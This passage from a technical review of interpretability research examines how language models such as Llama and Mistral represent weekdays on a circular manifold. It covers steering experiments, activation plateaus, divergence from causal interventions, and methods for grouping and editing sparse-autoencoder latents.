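
which is zero when they are identical. At each step, they take the distance from the output to the nearest point on the output curve, and they add up the 50 distances to get what they call the energy of the path.

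| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 0.34 ± 0.03 |
| Months | 1.09 ± 0.06 | 0.36 ± 0.01 |

The distances are small, even though their ratio is large. Over 50 steps, 0.93 averages about 0.019 per step. An output would be that far from the curve if it gave 3.7% of its probability to unrelated tokens where a natural output gave none. For the figure along the curve, the equivalent share is 1.4%. The damage is probably uneven across steps. If the middle ten steps accounted for all of it, the equivalent share during those steps would be 17%.

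The jumps are surprising if the model uses only the angle on a flat ring. A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through the directions of Tuesday and Wednesday in order, so an angle-only model should go through both days, even though the radius falls to 0.22 at the line's midpoint.

A loop that bends through extra dimensions can explain the difference. With the second circle of radius $r_2$ from the earlier example, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday has these inner products with the candidate days:

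$$\text{Monday or Thursday: } 0.050 + 0.812\,r_2^2, \qquad \text{Tuesday or Wednesday: } 0.200 - 0.562\,r_2^2 .$$

Once $r_2$ exceeds 0.33, neither Tuesday nor Wednesday is the best match anywhere on the line, and the top answer jumps from Monday to Thursday. Karkada and colleagues' theory suggests a value for months well above that threshold. The bend is only one possible explanation, because the two experiments also differ in layer, token and task, but it is still a reason not to extend the angle rule from layer 5 of Mistral to every layer of every model.

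Linear changes in the logits can also explain the unrelated tokens. Suppose "Monday" has a logit of 20 at Monday's average and 12 at Thursday's, "Thursday" has the reverse, and both logits change linearly between the two averages. Both are then 16 at the midpoint, so another token with a constant logit of 17 would rank above them there, even though it ranks below the correct day at each end. The same could happen after zeroing a latent, if what remains supports several days weakly and none strongly.

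Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and optimising the activations to produce it, starting from a straight line. The resulting weekday paths stayed fairly close to the activation curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. Natural outputs therefore tend to come from activations near the curve, but an $R^2$ of 0.77 does not rule out normal outputs from activations some way off it.

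Straight-line steering replaced the entire activation, whereas steering along the curve replaced only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. This difference could bias the comparison. It should matter little for weekdays, because the 49 activations span at most 48 dimensions around their average, so the 64 components capture all their variation. The activations from the 84 month prompts can span up to 83 dimensions, so some of the gap for months may come from what straight-line steering discarded outside the 64 components.

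The late layer is a bigger limitation because only a few layers remain after layer 28 to process the edit, and the position already nearly describes the output. Gupta and colleagues found that even steering along the curve produces abrupt steps when the edit is at layer 2.

Some activations inside the ring are natural. When Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days and grouped the results by duration, longer durations gave separate rings, and steering along them produced less certain answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that the activation for a sentence split evenly between two days has a radius 21% to 27% smaller than the activation for a sentence that indicates a single day. Zeroing the 0° latent of the four-latent dictionary on Tuesday shrinks the radius by 22%, so later layers might respond to the result as they would to an uncertain Wednesday.

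### When leaving the natural range does harm

Neither study of the circle examines what happens inside the network when an activation is abnormal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study this for causal interventions in general in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, using a proof, measurements and small constructed networks.

The proof concerns edits that exchange single coordinates between two natural activations. In a filled disc of radius $r$ centred on zero, the points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on the edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Every such exchange between points in a set gives another point in the set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. The only convex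 shapes that do are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

Zeroing a latent is an exchange of this kind if the coordinates are the dictionary's coefficients. In the four-latent dictionary, the 90° latent is zero on Friday, so zeroing it on Tuesday replaces Tuesday's value with Friday's. Tuesday's coefficients go from (0.623, 0.782, 0, 0) to (0.623, 0, 0, 0), a combination that no point on the ring has. The theorem guarantees only that some exchange produces a point outside the natural set, but the radius formula applies to this particular exchange.

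Resample ablation can also move points off the circle. If Monday receives Wednesday's coefficient of 0.975 on the 90° latent, it moves outward to a radius of 1.40, whereas zeroing in this dictionary can only move points inward.

Grant and colleagues measured the divergence for three methods:

- adding the difference between two average activations
- passing activations through a sparse autoencoder
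- distributed alignment search, which learns a set of dimensions to exchange between prompts

Earth mover's distance is roughly the average distance the points of one set must travel to match another. For all three methods, this distance was larger between natural and edited activations than between two sets of natural activations. The autoencoder test used 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct, with no latent removed, so the divergence there came entirely from the reconstruction error. An experimenter who keeps that error when zeroing a latent avoids this divergence.

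Divergence can be harmless. If a layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $M$ and the edit adds a vector $v$ with $Mv = 0$, the layer's output doesn't change. Grant and colleagues also describe a layer that uses only the sign of a number, so changing the number's size has no effect. Similarly, if a model's top answer depends only on the angle, changing the radius would not affect that answer. But Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. Shrinking the radius could leave a claim about which day the model picks intact but invalidate a claim about how confident it is.

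The harmful kind of divergence activates what the researchers call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. They built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, and added the difference between the class averages to inputs from B. The network then classified them as A, as intended. But in one of the two cases, the change came entirely from a neuron that is inactive for every natural input of either class. The result seems to show how the network recognises A, but it depends on a mechanism the network doesn't use to recognise natural examples.

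A similar neuron is easy to construct for weekdays. On the cone, Monday is (2, 1, 0), and every other day has a smaller second coordinate. A neuron with weights (−0.6, 1, 0) and no offset has an input of −0.2 for Monday and less for the other days, so it is inactive on all seven. It is also inactive when no weekday is present. If a dictionary has a general weekday latent, zeroing it turns Monday into (0, 1, 0), and the neuron's input rises to 1.

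Edits that move a point inside the ring are safer in this respect. If changing the day in a sentence changes only the position on the ring, the edited point is a weighted average of natural activations. A neuron's input is a weighted sum, so a neuron in the next layer that is below its threshold for all seven days is also below it for any average of them, and the edit cannot turn it on. This argument is only approximate for Llama and Mistral, whose neurons switch off gradually. It also covers only one layer. Every point on the straight lines that Wurgaft and colleagues followed is an average of two days, and the outputs still became abnormal.

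Grant and colleagues have another example that closely resembles two latents that partly cancel. A network computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$$

and decides by the sign of $y$. On natural inputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they have no influence. For the input (3, 3, 1, 1), $y$ is 1. Setting $h_1$ to zero makes $y$ equal to −2 and reverses the decision, which makes $h_1$ look essential. They consider such exact balance unlikely in real weights. Delisle and Tan's results suggest that a partial version is common among the latents for one dominant direction.

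An edit can also appear harmless until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended their first network with a third class, C, and an extra input from the context. When the extra input is below 0.75, the edited activation gives class A, as intended. When the input is between 0.75 and 1, the edited activation gives class C, which no natural activation would produce at those values. Checking for such effects in every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting the divergence and testing each intervention in several contexts.

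These networks show that harmful divergence can occur, but not how often it does. In other artificial tasks, alignments that caused more divergence also worked less well on classes they hadn't been trained on, and divergence explained 73% of the variation in accuracy across 30 training runs. Grant and colleagues have no general method for distinguishing harmful from harmless divergence, and they did not test zeroing a single latent.

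### Two ways to misread a zeroed latent

The experiments on the circle differ from zeroing a tile mainly in what they do to the rest of the activation:

| Edit | What it does to the ring position | What happens to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Circular probe | sets it to any chosen radius and angle | becomes the average over all prompts |
| Straight-line steering | moves it towards another day's average | becomes a mixture of two day averages |
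| Zeroing one tile | subtracts one decoder direction | stays as it was, apart from anything else the tile contains |

A latent may matter even if zeroing it leaves the answer unchanged. The edit may shorten the ring component without rotating it much, so the top answer stays the same but becomes less probable. Other latents, the error term or the bends in the loop may still encode the day. The edit may also be at too late a layer, after the model has copied the day to the token where it computes the answer.

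Recording the probabilities of all seven days, not just the most likely one, would reveal a loss of confidence, but not a backup that fully compensates for the edit or a copy made in an earlier layer. To detect those, the researcher needs a stronger edit at the same layer and token, such as replacing the whole activation with one from another day. If even that doesn't change the answer, the researcher can't conclude anything about the latent from the null result.

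Conversely, a change in the output does not prove that the model normally uses the latent in the way its label suggests. If zeroing the "Wednesday" latent makes the model treat Tuesday as Monday, the latent affects the output, but the specific error comes from how the dictionary divides the ring. The change might also come from a neuron that natural activations never switch on, or from a neighbouring latent whose sideways component the zeroed latent normally cancels.

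A common control is to subtract a random vector of the same length, as Dalili and Mahdavi did with their weekday block. This catches damage that any edit of that size would cause. It would miss a broken cancellation, because a random direction is unlikely to line up with the component that the zeroed latent had been cancelling. Detecting a broken cancellation requires splitting the latent's contribution, as Delisle and Tan did, and removing only the part outside the directions in which weekdays vary. If most of the effect still occurs, it isn't evidence about weekdays.

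## Whether positions between weekdays mean anything

Zeroing a latent can leave an activation partway between two days, but the geometry alone isn't enough to tell whether that position means anything. Researchers get the weekday circle by averaging the activations for each day and fitting a smooth curve through the seven averages, so the parts of the curve between days come from the fit. The curve may follow a continuous quantity, such as time within the week, in which case a point between Monday and Tuesday could mean Monday night. Or the model may have seven separate states that happen to form a ring, and the positions between them may mean nothing.

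Gupta and colleagues call the first possibility the continuous manifold assumption. Some steering methods depend on it. For instance, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* steers by interpolating smoothly between averages, such as the average for "Wednesday" tokens.

### "Very early on Monday"

Engels and colleagues provided early evidence for continuity. They described the space between neighbouring days in their dictionary clusters as empty, so they wrote phrases that should fall in the gaps, such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They ran these through Mistral 7B and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane where the plain day names vary most. The early version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the late version closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

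Engels and colleagues showed this only in a plot. They didn't compare the shifts with those from phrases unrelated to time or test whether the shifts affect the model's output.

### Steps around the ring

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested the assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They put each of the seven days into 20 neutral sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train". Calendar arithmetic would have been a poor choice for the main test because it makes the model choose between day names, which could produce separate states by itself. Day names get 74% of the next-token probability on arithmetic prompts, but only 2% at the end of the neutral sentences.

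They changed the activation at the weekday token to

$$x' = x + \sigma(u) - c_s ,$$

where $c_s$ is the average activation for the day in the sentence and $\sigma(u)$ is the point at position $u$ on the fitted curve. Like zeroing a latent, this leaves the rest of the activation in place. They moved $u$ around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 and recorded the output probabilities and the later activations at the final full stop.

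In Llama, equal steps hardly changed the output near each day but changed it sharply between days, so a full turn produced seven flat stretches separated by jumps. This contrast grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 made the response much smoother, which explains the smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues saw there.

### Activation plateaus

The flat stretches are activation plateaus, regions in which changing an activation has little effect on later layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, produced them in GPT-2 Large by taking two prompts that differ only in their last token and gradually changing an early activation from its value on the first prompt to its value on the second. For some pairs, the output changed steadily. For others, it stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped at the plateau's boundary, and then stayed close to the second's.

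Boundaries get sharper with more layers between the edit and the measurement. Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the boundaries to the MLPs. When they froze the MLP outputs at their averages, the plateaus disappeared, whereas freezing the attention outputs had little effect. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that plateaus are absent in untrained models and develop during training. They also found that dissimilar prompts occupy different plateaus.

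Low sensitivity became a sign of natural activations because of an experiment on GPT-2 small by Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. When they rotated real activations in random directions, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output changed immediately. They suggest that the model performs error correction. Packing many features into overlapping directions creates a little interference from each, and error correction would keep these small disturbances from affecting the output.

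### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues mapped sensitivity around the weekday ring using the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each entry of the layer 28 activation changes with each entry of the layer 2 activation. Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures sensitivity over all directions at once. They calculated the norm at 56 angles and 17 radii, from the ring's centre out to 1.6 times its radius.

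In Llama, the norm had seven minima, one at each day. These extended inward and outward from the ring as seven spokes, with more sensitive regions between them. The pattern fits the radius-and-angle sweep by Engels and colleagues, in which the model's top answer depended on the angle. The spokes are quite shallow, though, as the ratio of sensitivity between the days to sensitivity at the days shows:

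| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (the norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Only movement along the ring gives a large contrast. The norm combines thousands of directions, most of them unrelated to weekdays, so it differs by just 12% in Llama and hardly at all in GPT-2 XL. The evidence for separate states is therefore much stronger in the two larger models.

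The day names themselves could have created the sevenfold pattern, because steering around the ring changes their scores a lot even when their probabilities are tiny. Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output and recalculated the probabilities. The changes became smaller, but all seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores followed the pattern most closely weren't day names, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of day names than a random token's.

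Low sensitivity still doesn't reliably show that an activation is natural. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that sensitivity at a single point doesn't distinguish real activations from realistic synthetic ones, but sensitivity in the region between two activations does. It usually peaks between two real activations, while two synthetic ones tend to share a single basin. A classifier based on the height of the peak scored between 0.938 and 0.996 in the models they tested, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

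For weekdays, this makes the peaks between the days better evidence than the low values at the days themselves. However, Finlayson and colleagues compared activations from unrelated texts. They expect more complicated results for very similar activations, which may lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

The cause of plateaus is also unsettled. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) suggests that they could come from general robustness acquired in training, or from a mechanism that returns slightly displaced activations to a manifold. With such a mechanism, plateaus could exist around a continuous curve. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the doubts about plateaus limit how far the sensitivity pattern supports discrete states, and that the high values between days could be specific to how they fitted the curve.

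### Time of day

If positions between weekdays correspond to something in ordinary language, some inputs should produce activations there. Gupta and colleagues first tried clock times, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" for 22 hours and all seven days. The activations varied most along a direction that followed the hour, and the next two directions of greatest variation contained the weekday ring. The plane of the ring contained only 0.2% of the variation between hours.

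The remaining 0.2% followed the pattern Engels and colleagues had seen, with early times closer to the previous day and late times closer to the next. But the shift was never more than 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If the hours of a day filled that day's share of the ring, midnight would lie about 26° from the day's average. Phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

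They then tested whether the model uses the small shift. The prompts ended just before a time, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and they calculated the average predicted hour from 625 ways of writing a clock time. If the ring represents time continuously, moving the weekday activation halfway to the next or previous day should change the predicted time by about twelve hours. It changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes). An equally long edit along the part of the early-to-late difference that lies off the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on its direction. The model therefore represents the time of day at the weekday token, but not by position on the ring.

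### Uncertainty between two days

A point between Monday and Wednesday might instead mean "Monday or Wednesday". The main test used 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference ranging from "always" on the first day and "never" on the second to the reverse. Gupta and colleagues recorded the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

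When a sentence expressed doubt between two days, the activations formed two groups, one near each candidate day, rather than gathering at the average of the two. On an even ring of radius 1, the average of Monday and Wednesday would lie on Tuesday's spoke at a radius of 0.62. The activations moved towards the centre as the preference became more even. At an even split, the radius was 21% to 27% smaller than for a firm statement, but the distance from the nearest spoke barely changed. When the sentence favoured the other candidate day, 76% to 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke.

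Five other ways of expressing doubt, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern for days two or three apart, but the groups for neighbouring days are too close together to separate cleanly.

A small radius doesn't always indicate uncertainty. Even the firm statements about days two apart had an average radius of only 0.56, and numerical wording put the activations closer to the centre than words such as "usually" did. In ordinary text, the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at tokens after the weekday. Radius seems to measure how much information a token carries about the day, and uncertainty is one reason it can be low. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether changing the radius makes the model less certain, so the link between radius and uncertainty is only a correlation.

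### Weekdays in ordinary text

A broader search covered nearly 50,000 web excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday. Some were used to find the plane of the ring, and the remaining 32,799 were analysed. The gaps between weekdays seem full at first, because activations for the same day typically scatter 0.65 ring radii around their average, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart.

Most of this scatter comes from the context rather than the day. For every excerpt, the researchers replaced the last word with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and left seven distinct clusters. Different contexts shift the whole ring and change its size somewhat but barely rotate it.

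The search could find only intermediate positions that occur on the day names themselves, because every excerpt ended in one.

### What follows for zeroing a latent

If the model has seven separate states, a dictionary with one latent per day may match the model's own divisions. Zeroing the Monday latent would then remove one state rather than an arbitrary piece of a circle. No one has checked whether the decoder directions of weekday latents line up with the spokes, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim provide some general support for treating decoder directions as meaningful. They pushed activations in Gemma 2 9B along pairs of decoder directions and along mixtures of the two. If the model responded only to the size of the push, relative to its sensitivity in each direction, their fitted exponent would be 2. For frequently active latents it averaged 2.28, so an even mixture has to go about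 4% further than a push along one direction to have the same effect. This difference is small, but random directions showed none.

Zeroing one of Tuesday's latents in the 24-latent dictionary mainly pulls the point inward, off the circle. Edits like this may be less disruptive than the new position suggests. Later layers might respond as they would to a sentence that is vague about the day, rather than to nonsense. This is an extrapolation, because the edit roughly halves the radius, whereas an even split between two days shrank it by only about a quarter. Gupta and colleagues also measured that smaller change at the full stop in a late layer. At the word "Monday", the model has not yet processed the later mention of Tuesday.

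The result is harder to predict when a point ends up between two spokes. In the four-latent dictionary, zeroing the 90° latent on Tuesday puts the point on Monday's spoke, so a model with seven-state behaviour would answer as if the day were Monday. Zeroing the same latent on Thursday is a smaller edit, but it leaves the point midway between Thursday and Friday, where a small movement along the ring has the largest effect. The reconstruction error or the rest of the sentence could decide which day the model uses. An average over many sentences might show a moderate effect even if every sentence produced a clear Thursday or a clear Friday.

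These predictions depend on the layer, since the steps are sharp after an early edit and much weaker after a late one. They also assume that the edited point stays near the surface that Gupta and colleagues mapped. If a decoder direction points out of that surface, the map doesn't cover the edited point.

The Tuesday edit moves the point by 0.78 ring radii. If the scatter in ordinary text is roughly Gaussian and equally wide in both directions of the plane, about a quarter of ordinary Tuesdays lie at least that far from Tuesday's average. After subtracting the shift that all seven days share, almost none do. An edited activation can therefore look ordinary among all weekday activations but be very unusual for its own sentence, so a better way to judge whether it is natural is to compare it with activations from the same sentence containing each of the other days.

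A related reason to keep the reconstruction error comes from *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024), which found that activations built entirely from SAE latents lack the plateaus around real activations, even when the latents are chosen to resemble the combinations in real ones. Subtracting one latent from a real activation preserves far more of that activation, but nobody has measured how much of the plateau remains.

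### Concepts with more values

Weekdays are unusually well suited to being represented as separate states because there are exactly seven, each with its own name. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest colour as a better test of continuity.

Years have many more values than weekdays. In GPT-2 small, Modell and colleagues found the years of the twentieth century nearly in order along a curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Modell later fitted a curve to activations from Llama 2 7B for songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Adding points from the curve to the activation at the end of a title made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of the target. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and disappeared by layer 20.

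This supports a finer scale than seven states, but it doesn't rule out steps. Modell's method penalises sharp bends, so the fitted curve is smooth partly by design. The reported probabilities are averages over 1,400 works, and steps that fall at different places for different works would look gradual once averaged. A rotation of the fitted features also roughly separated the decades, so the model may represent time partly in ten-year blocks.

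Evidence on colour is thinner. Modell and colleagues found colour names in the order of the colour wheel, but in a text embedding model. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared six models' activations for colour descriptions with a standard map of how people perceive colour. Agreement stayed between 0 and about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match, peaking in early to middle layers and falling towards the output. The paper didn't test points between named colours.

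*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* includes ages among its examples of ordered concepts, but interpolating between averages assumes the points in between are meaningful. To test this assumption for ages or colours, researchers would need to repeat the early-layer sensitivity map and find inputs that naturally fall between the named values.

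## Edits that act on the whole circle

Zeroing one latent changes the activation along a single direction, and the result depends on how the dictionary happened to divide the circle. An experimenter can avoid this by replacing everything the activation holds about the weekday at once. If $P$ is the projection onto the subspace that contains the weekday part, the edit is

$$x' = x - Px + Pt ,$$

where $t$ is a target value. Everything outside the subspace stays as it was. To make this edit, the experimenter has to find the subspace, usually by finding the latents that describe the circle together, and then has to decide what to put there.

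### Finding the latents that share a circle

Engels and colleagues found the weekdays by grouping latents whose decoder directions were similar. Whether this works depends on how the dictionary tiles the ring. Seven evenly spaced tiles on a flat ring each have a similarity of 0.62 to their neighbours. This is above the 0.5 threshold used for Mistral 7B, so linking neighbours puts all seven in one group. With four tiles, neighbours are perpendicular, so the method doesn't group them. Suppose each of the four also contains a copy of the shared part $w$. If $w$ has length 2 and the ring has radius 1, the similarity between neighbours rises to 0.8 and the method groups all four.

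The alternative is to look at which latents fire together. Raw counts are misleading, though. A latent that fires on almost every token fires together with everything, and separate concepts such as weekdays and clock times often appear in the same sentences. To deal with both problems, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* borrows the Ising model from physics, where it describes magnets whose atoms point up or down and influence one another. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ when latent $i$ is on and $-1$ when it is off. The model adds up contributions from single latents and from pairs of latents to get the log-probability of each on-off pattern:

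$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be on together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent once the state of every other latent is known. If a "Monday" latent and a "9 a.m." latent fire together only because both accompany a timetable latent, the model can fit the pattern with two couplings to the timetable latent and none between "Monday" and "9 a.m."

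With only two latents, the coupling has a simple form:

$$J = \tfrac14 \log \frac{p_{\text{both on}}\; p_{\text{both off}}}{p_{\text{only first on}}\; p_{\text{only second on}}} .$$

If two redundant Monday latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and fire together on 0.08%, $J$ is about 2.5. It would be 0 if they fired independently.

The signs distinguish the ways a dictionary can represent a manifold: couplings are positive under capture, negative under shattering and mixed under dilution. The paper summarises a group $G$ by the average sign of its couplings,

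$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \operatorname{sign}(J_{ab}),$$

which is $+1$ if every pair attracts and $-1$ if every pair excludes. For eight tiles around a ring, suppose each latent attracts its two neighbours and excludes the other five. Of the 28 pairs, 8 are positive and 20 negative, so $\rho$ is $-0.43$. Whether that counts as shattering or dilution depends on where one sets the threshold, which is reasonable for a dictionary that lies between the two.

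After fitting the couplings, the method ignores their signs and uses a standard algorithm to find densely connected groups of latents. Ignoring the signs lets it group latents that exclude each other as well as latents that fire together. It then keeps the groups whose coefficients vary mainly along a few principal components, as expected if the latents describe one low-dimensional shape.

### How well the grouping works

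The researchers compared five measures of similarity on a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, using the three strongest latents for each of the concepts days, colours and temperature. Decoder similarity and the correlation between coefficients failed to separate the concepts. Ising couplings separated them cleanly, but so did the probability that one latent is on given that another is, which is far easier to compute. The test used only nine latents, all selected using labelled examples. It is good evidence that co-activation separates concepts better than decoder similarity does, but weak evidence that the Ising model is worth the extra work.

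Without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias from a dictionary of 32,768 latents. It also found a group nobody had been looking for that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. The paper doesn't list weekdays among the groups recovered this way.

The researchers call the method a workaround. It works worst under dilution, the regime in which they place current dictionaries. Consistent attraction or consistent exclusion produces a well-defined group, but a mixture of the two makes the group's boundaries unclear. Latents that respond to several concepts also link groups that should be separate.

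Exclusion between rare latents is also hard to detect because even independent ones would seldom fire together. If a Monday latent and a Tuesday latent each fire on 0.1% of tokens, they would fire together by chance about once in a million tokens, so finding no joint firings in a million tokens is hardly evidence that they exclude each other. An experimenter who already knows the concept can get around this by using only day-of-the-week tokens, on which each latent might fire a seventh of the time, but a search for unknown concepts can't restrict the tokens this way.

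Once the group is known, it still has to be turned into a subspace. For days and colours, the Llama researchers captured the geometry most faithfully by projecting the full activations onto the span of the group's decoder directions. Reconstructions from the group's coefficients were less faithful, which favours editing the span over the coefficients. But a large group can span too many dimensions. The 77 month latents that Dalili and Mahdavi found in one Mistral dictionary could span far more than are necessary to represent twelve months, and replacing all those dimensions would also replace parts of unrelated concepts. Keeping only the leading principal components of the group's contribution avoids most of this unwanted replacement.

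### Four values to put in place of Monday

The choice of target determines what the edit measures. In the cone model, Monday at full intensity is $(2, 1, 0)$, where the first coordinate is the shared weekday part and the other two give the position on the ring. If the subspace covers all three dimensions, the main options are:

| Target | Monday becomes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zero every tile | (0, 0, 0) or (2, 0, 0), depending on the dictionary | with and without these latents |
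| Average over the seven days | (2, 0, 0) | Monday and a weekday that is no particular day |
| Another day, such as Tuesday | (2, 0.62, 0.78) | Monday and Tuesday |
| Average over tokens that aren't weekdays | near (0, 0, 0) | a weekday and no weekday |

**Zeroing every tile**, like zeroing one, has an effect that depends on where the dictionary put $w$. If a separate latent carries $w$ and the search left that latent out of the group, the edit removes only the day and not the whole weekday. Zeroing the group can therefore remove either one, and the experimenter has to check where the activations ended up to tell which.

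**The average over days** is mean ablation on the whole circle. It measures how much the output depends on which day it is, given that it is some day. The average is at the centre of the ring, and no day is near there. Gupta and colleagues found that even sentences split equally between two days give activations near one day or the other, so the centre doesn't seem to be how the model represents not knowing the day. Part of any change in the output could come from this unusual position.

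**Moving to another day** avoids the empty centre and gives a clear prediction, since the model should answer as if the sentence had contained "Tuesday", for example. To compare Monday with the other days in general, the experimenter should make six edits, one for each other day, and average the outputs. Averaging the six activations first would put the activation back near the empty centre, at $(2, -0.17, 0)$, because the ring positions of all seven days sum to zero and the average of the other six is therefore $-\tfrac16$ of Monday's. Moving to another day also can't show what the shared part does, because it leaves $w$ unchanged.

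**The average over tokens that aren't weekdays** is the only one of the four targets designed to represent the absence of the concept. It usually differs from zero because the directions for other concepts overlap slightly with the weekday subspace. If ordinary tokens average $(0.3, 0, 0.1)$ there, setting the component to zero leaves it 0.32 units from that average. The average also depends on which tokens are included. Averaging over all text includes commas and word fragments, but for "She called me on Monday", a closer comparison would use words that fit the same slot, such as "Skype".

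The targets in the table are for Monday at full intensity. At half intensity, Monday is $(1, 0.5, 0)$, and replacing it with the average over days, $(2, 0, 0)$, would remove the day but double the strength of the weekday part. Clearing only the plane of the ring gives $(1, 0, 0)$, which leaves that strength unchanged. Likewise, rotating the ring component changes only the day, whereas writing in Tuesday's average also changes the intensity.

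The right measurement also depends on the target. In a sentence that calls for a weekday, moving to the average over days should leave the total probability of weekday names roughly unchanged but spread it more evenly among them. Moving to the average over non-weekday tokens should lower the total. Moving to Tuesday should neither even out the probabilities nor lower their total, so its effect has to be measured for each day separately.

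### Writing a day into the dictionary's own plane

Engels and colleagues tested an edit of the third kind in a plane found with an SAE. Their cluster of weekday latents from layer 8 of Mistral 7B forms a ring in the plane of its second and third principal components. Activations from the weekday arithmetic prompts also formed a ring when projected onto that plane. They then fitted a circular probe within the plane and used it to write a different starting day into the activations.

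The score is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day, so a negative score means the new answer has the higher logit. The average was −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with a probe fitted directly to the activations. These averages correspond to geometric mean odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favor of the new answer. The edit using the SAE's plane was therefore nearly as strong as the one using a probe made for the task.

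The SAE probe did much better than the dedicated probe when the researchers used the layer 8 probes at layer 6. It scored −2.32, while the dedicated probe scored 0.029 and so failed to favour the new answer. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one. A more mundane explanation is that the dedicated probe, trained on only 49 prompts, picked up details of layer 8 that don't carry over, while the SAE had learned from ordinary text.

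Either way, a plane assembled from many latents can control the day, even if no single latent in the group does. The edit used the latents only to locate the plane and didn't set any latent's coefficient. It also replaced the rest of the activation with an average, so it doesn't show how well editing the same plane would work with the rest left in place.

The way an edit writes in the new value can matter as much as the choice of plane. To steer Llama, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* takes the difference between a target point and the average of the whole manifold, and adds it to the activation for a fixed prompt. For temperature, if the prompt gives a value near the middle of the range, its activation is already near the average, so adding the difference is close to replacing the value. The days of the week form a ring, and no day is near its average, so the same edit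 mixes the old day with the new one. Adding Friday's offset to a prompt about Thursday gives a point midway between the two in angle, at 1.8 times the normal radius. Adding Sunday's offset instead gives a point between Friday and Saturday, at 0.45 times the normal radius. To put the activation at Sunday, the edit also has to subtract Thursday's position, as the formula at the start of this section does.

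### Dictionaries whose unit is a subspace

Searching for groups afterwards would be unnecessary if the dictionary kept each circle together in the first place. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed such dictionaries at Goodfire and call them block-sparse featurizers. In place of single latents, they use blocks of several directions that turn on and off together. The reconstruction is

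$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g ,$$

where $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a short list of coefficients, one for each direction. Training limits how many blocks are on but lets the coefficients within an active block take any values, including negative ones. Allowing only non-negative values would confine each block to a wedge of its subspace. The three versions differ in how they choose the active blocks:

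- The vanilla version keeps the $k$ blocks whose coefficient lists have the greatest length, $\lVert z_g \rVert$.
- The Grassmannian version does the same, but makes the directions within a block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding.
- The group lasso version charges a penalty for the total length of all the blocks' coefficient lists, and turns off any block whose length falls below a threshold.

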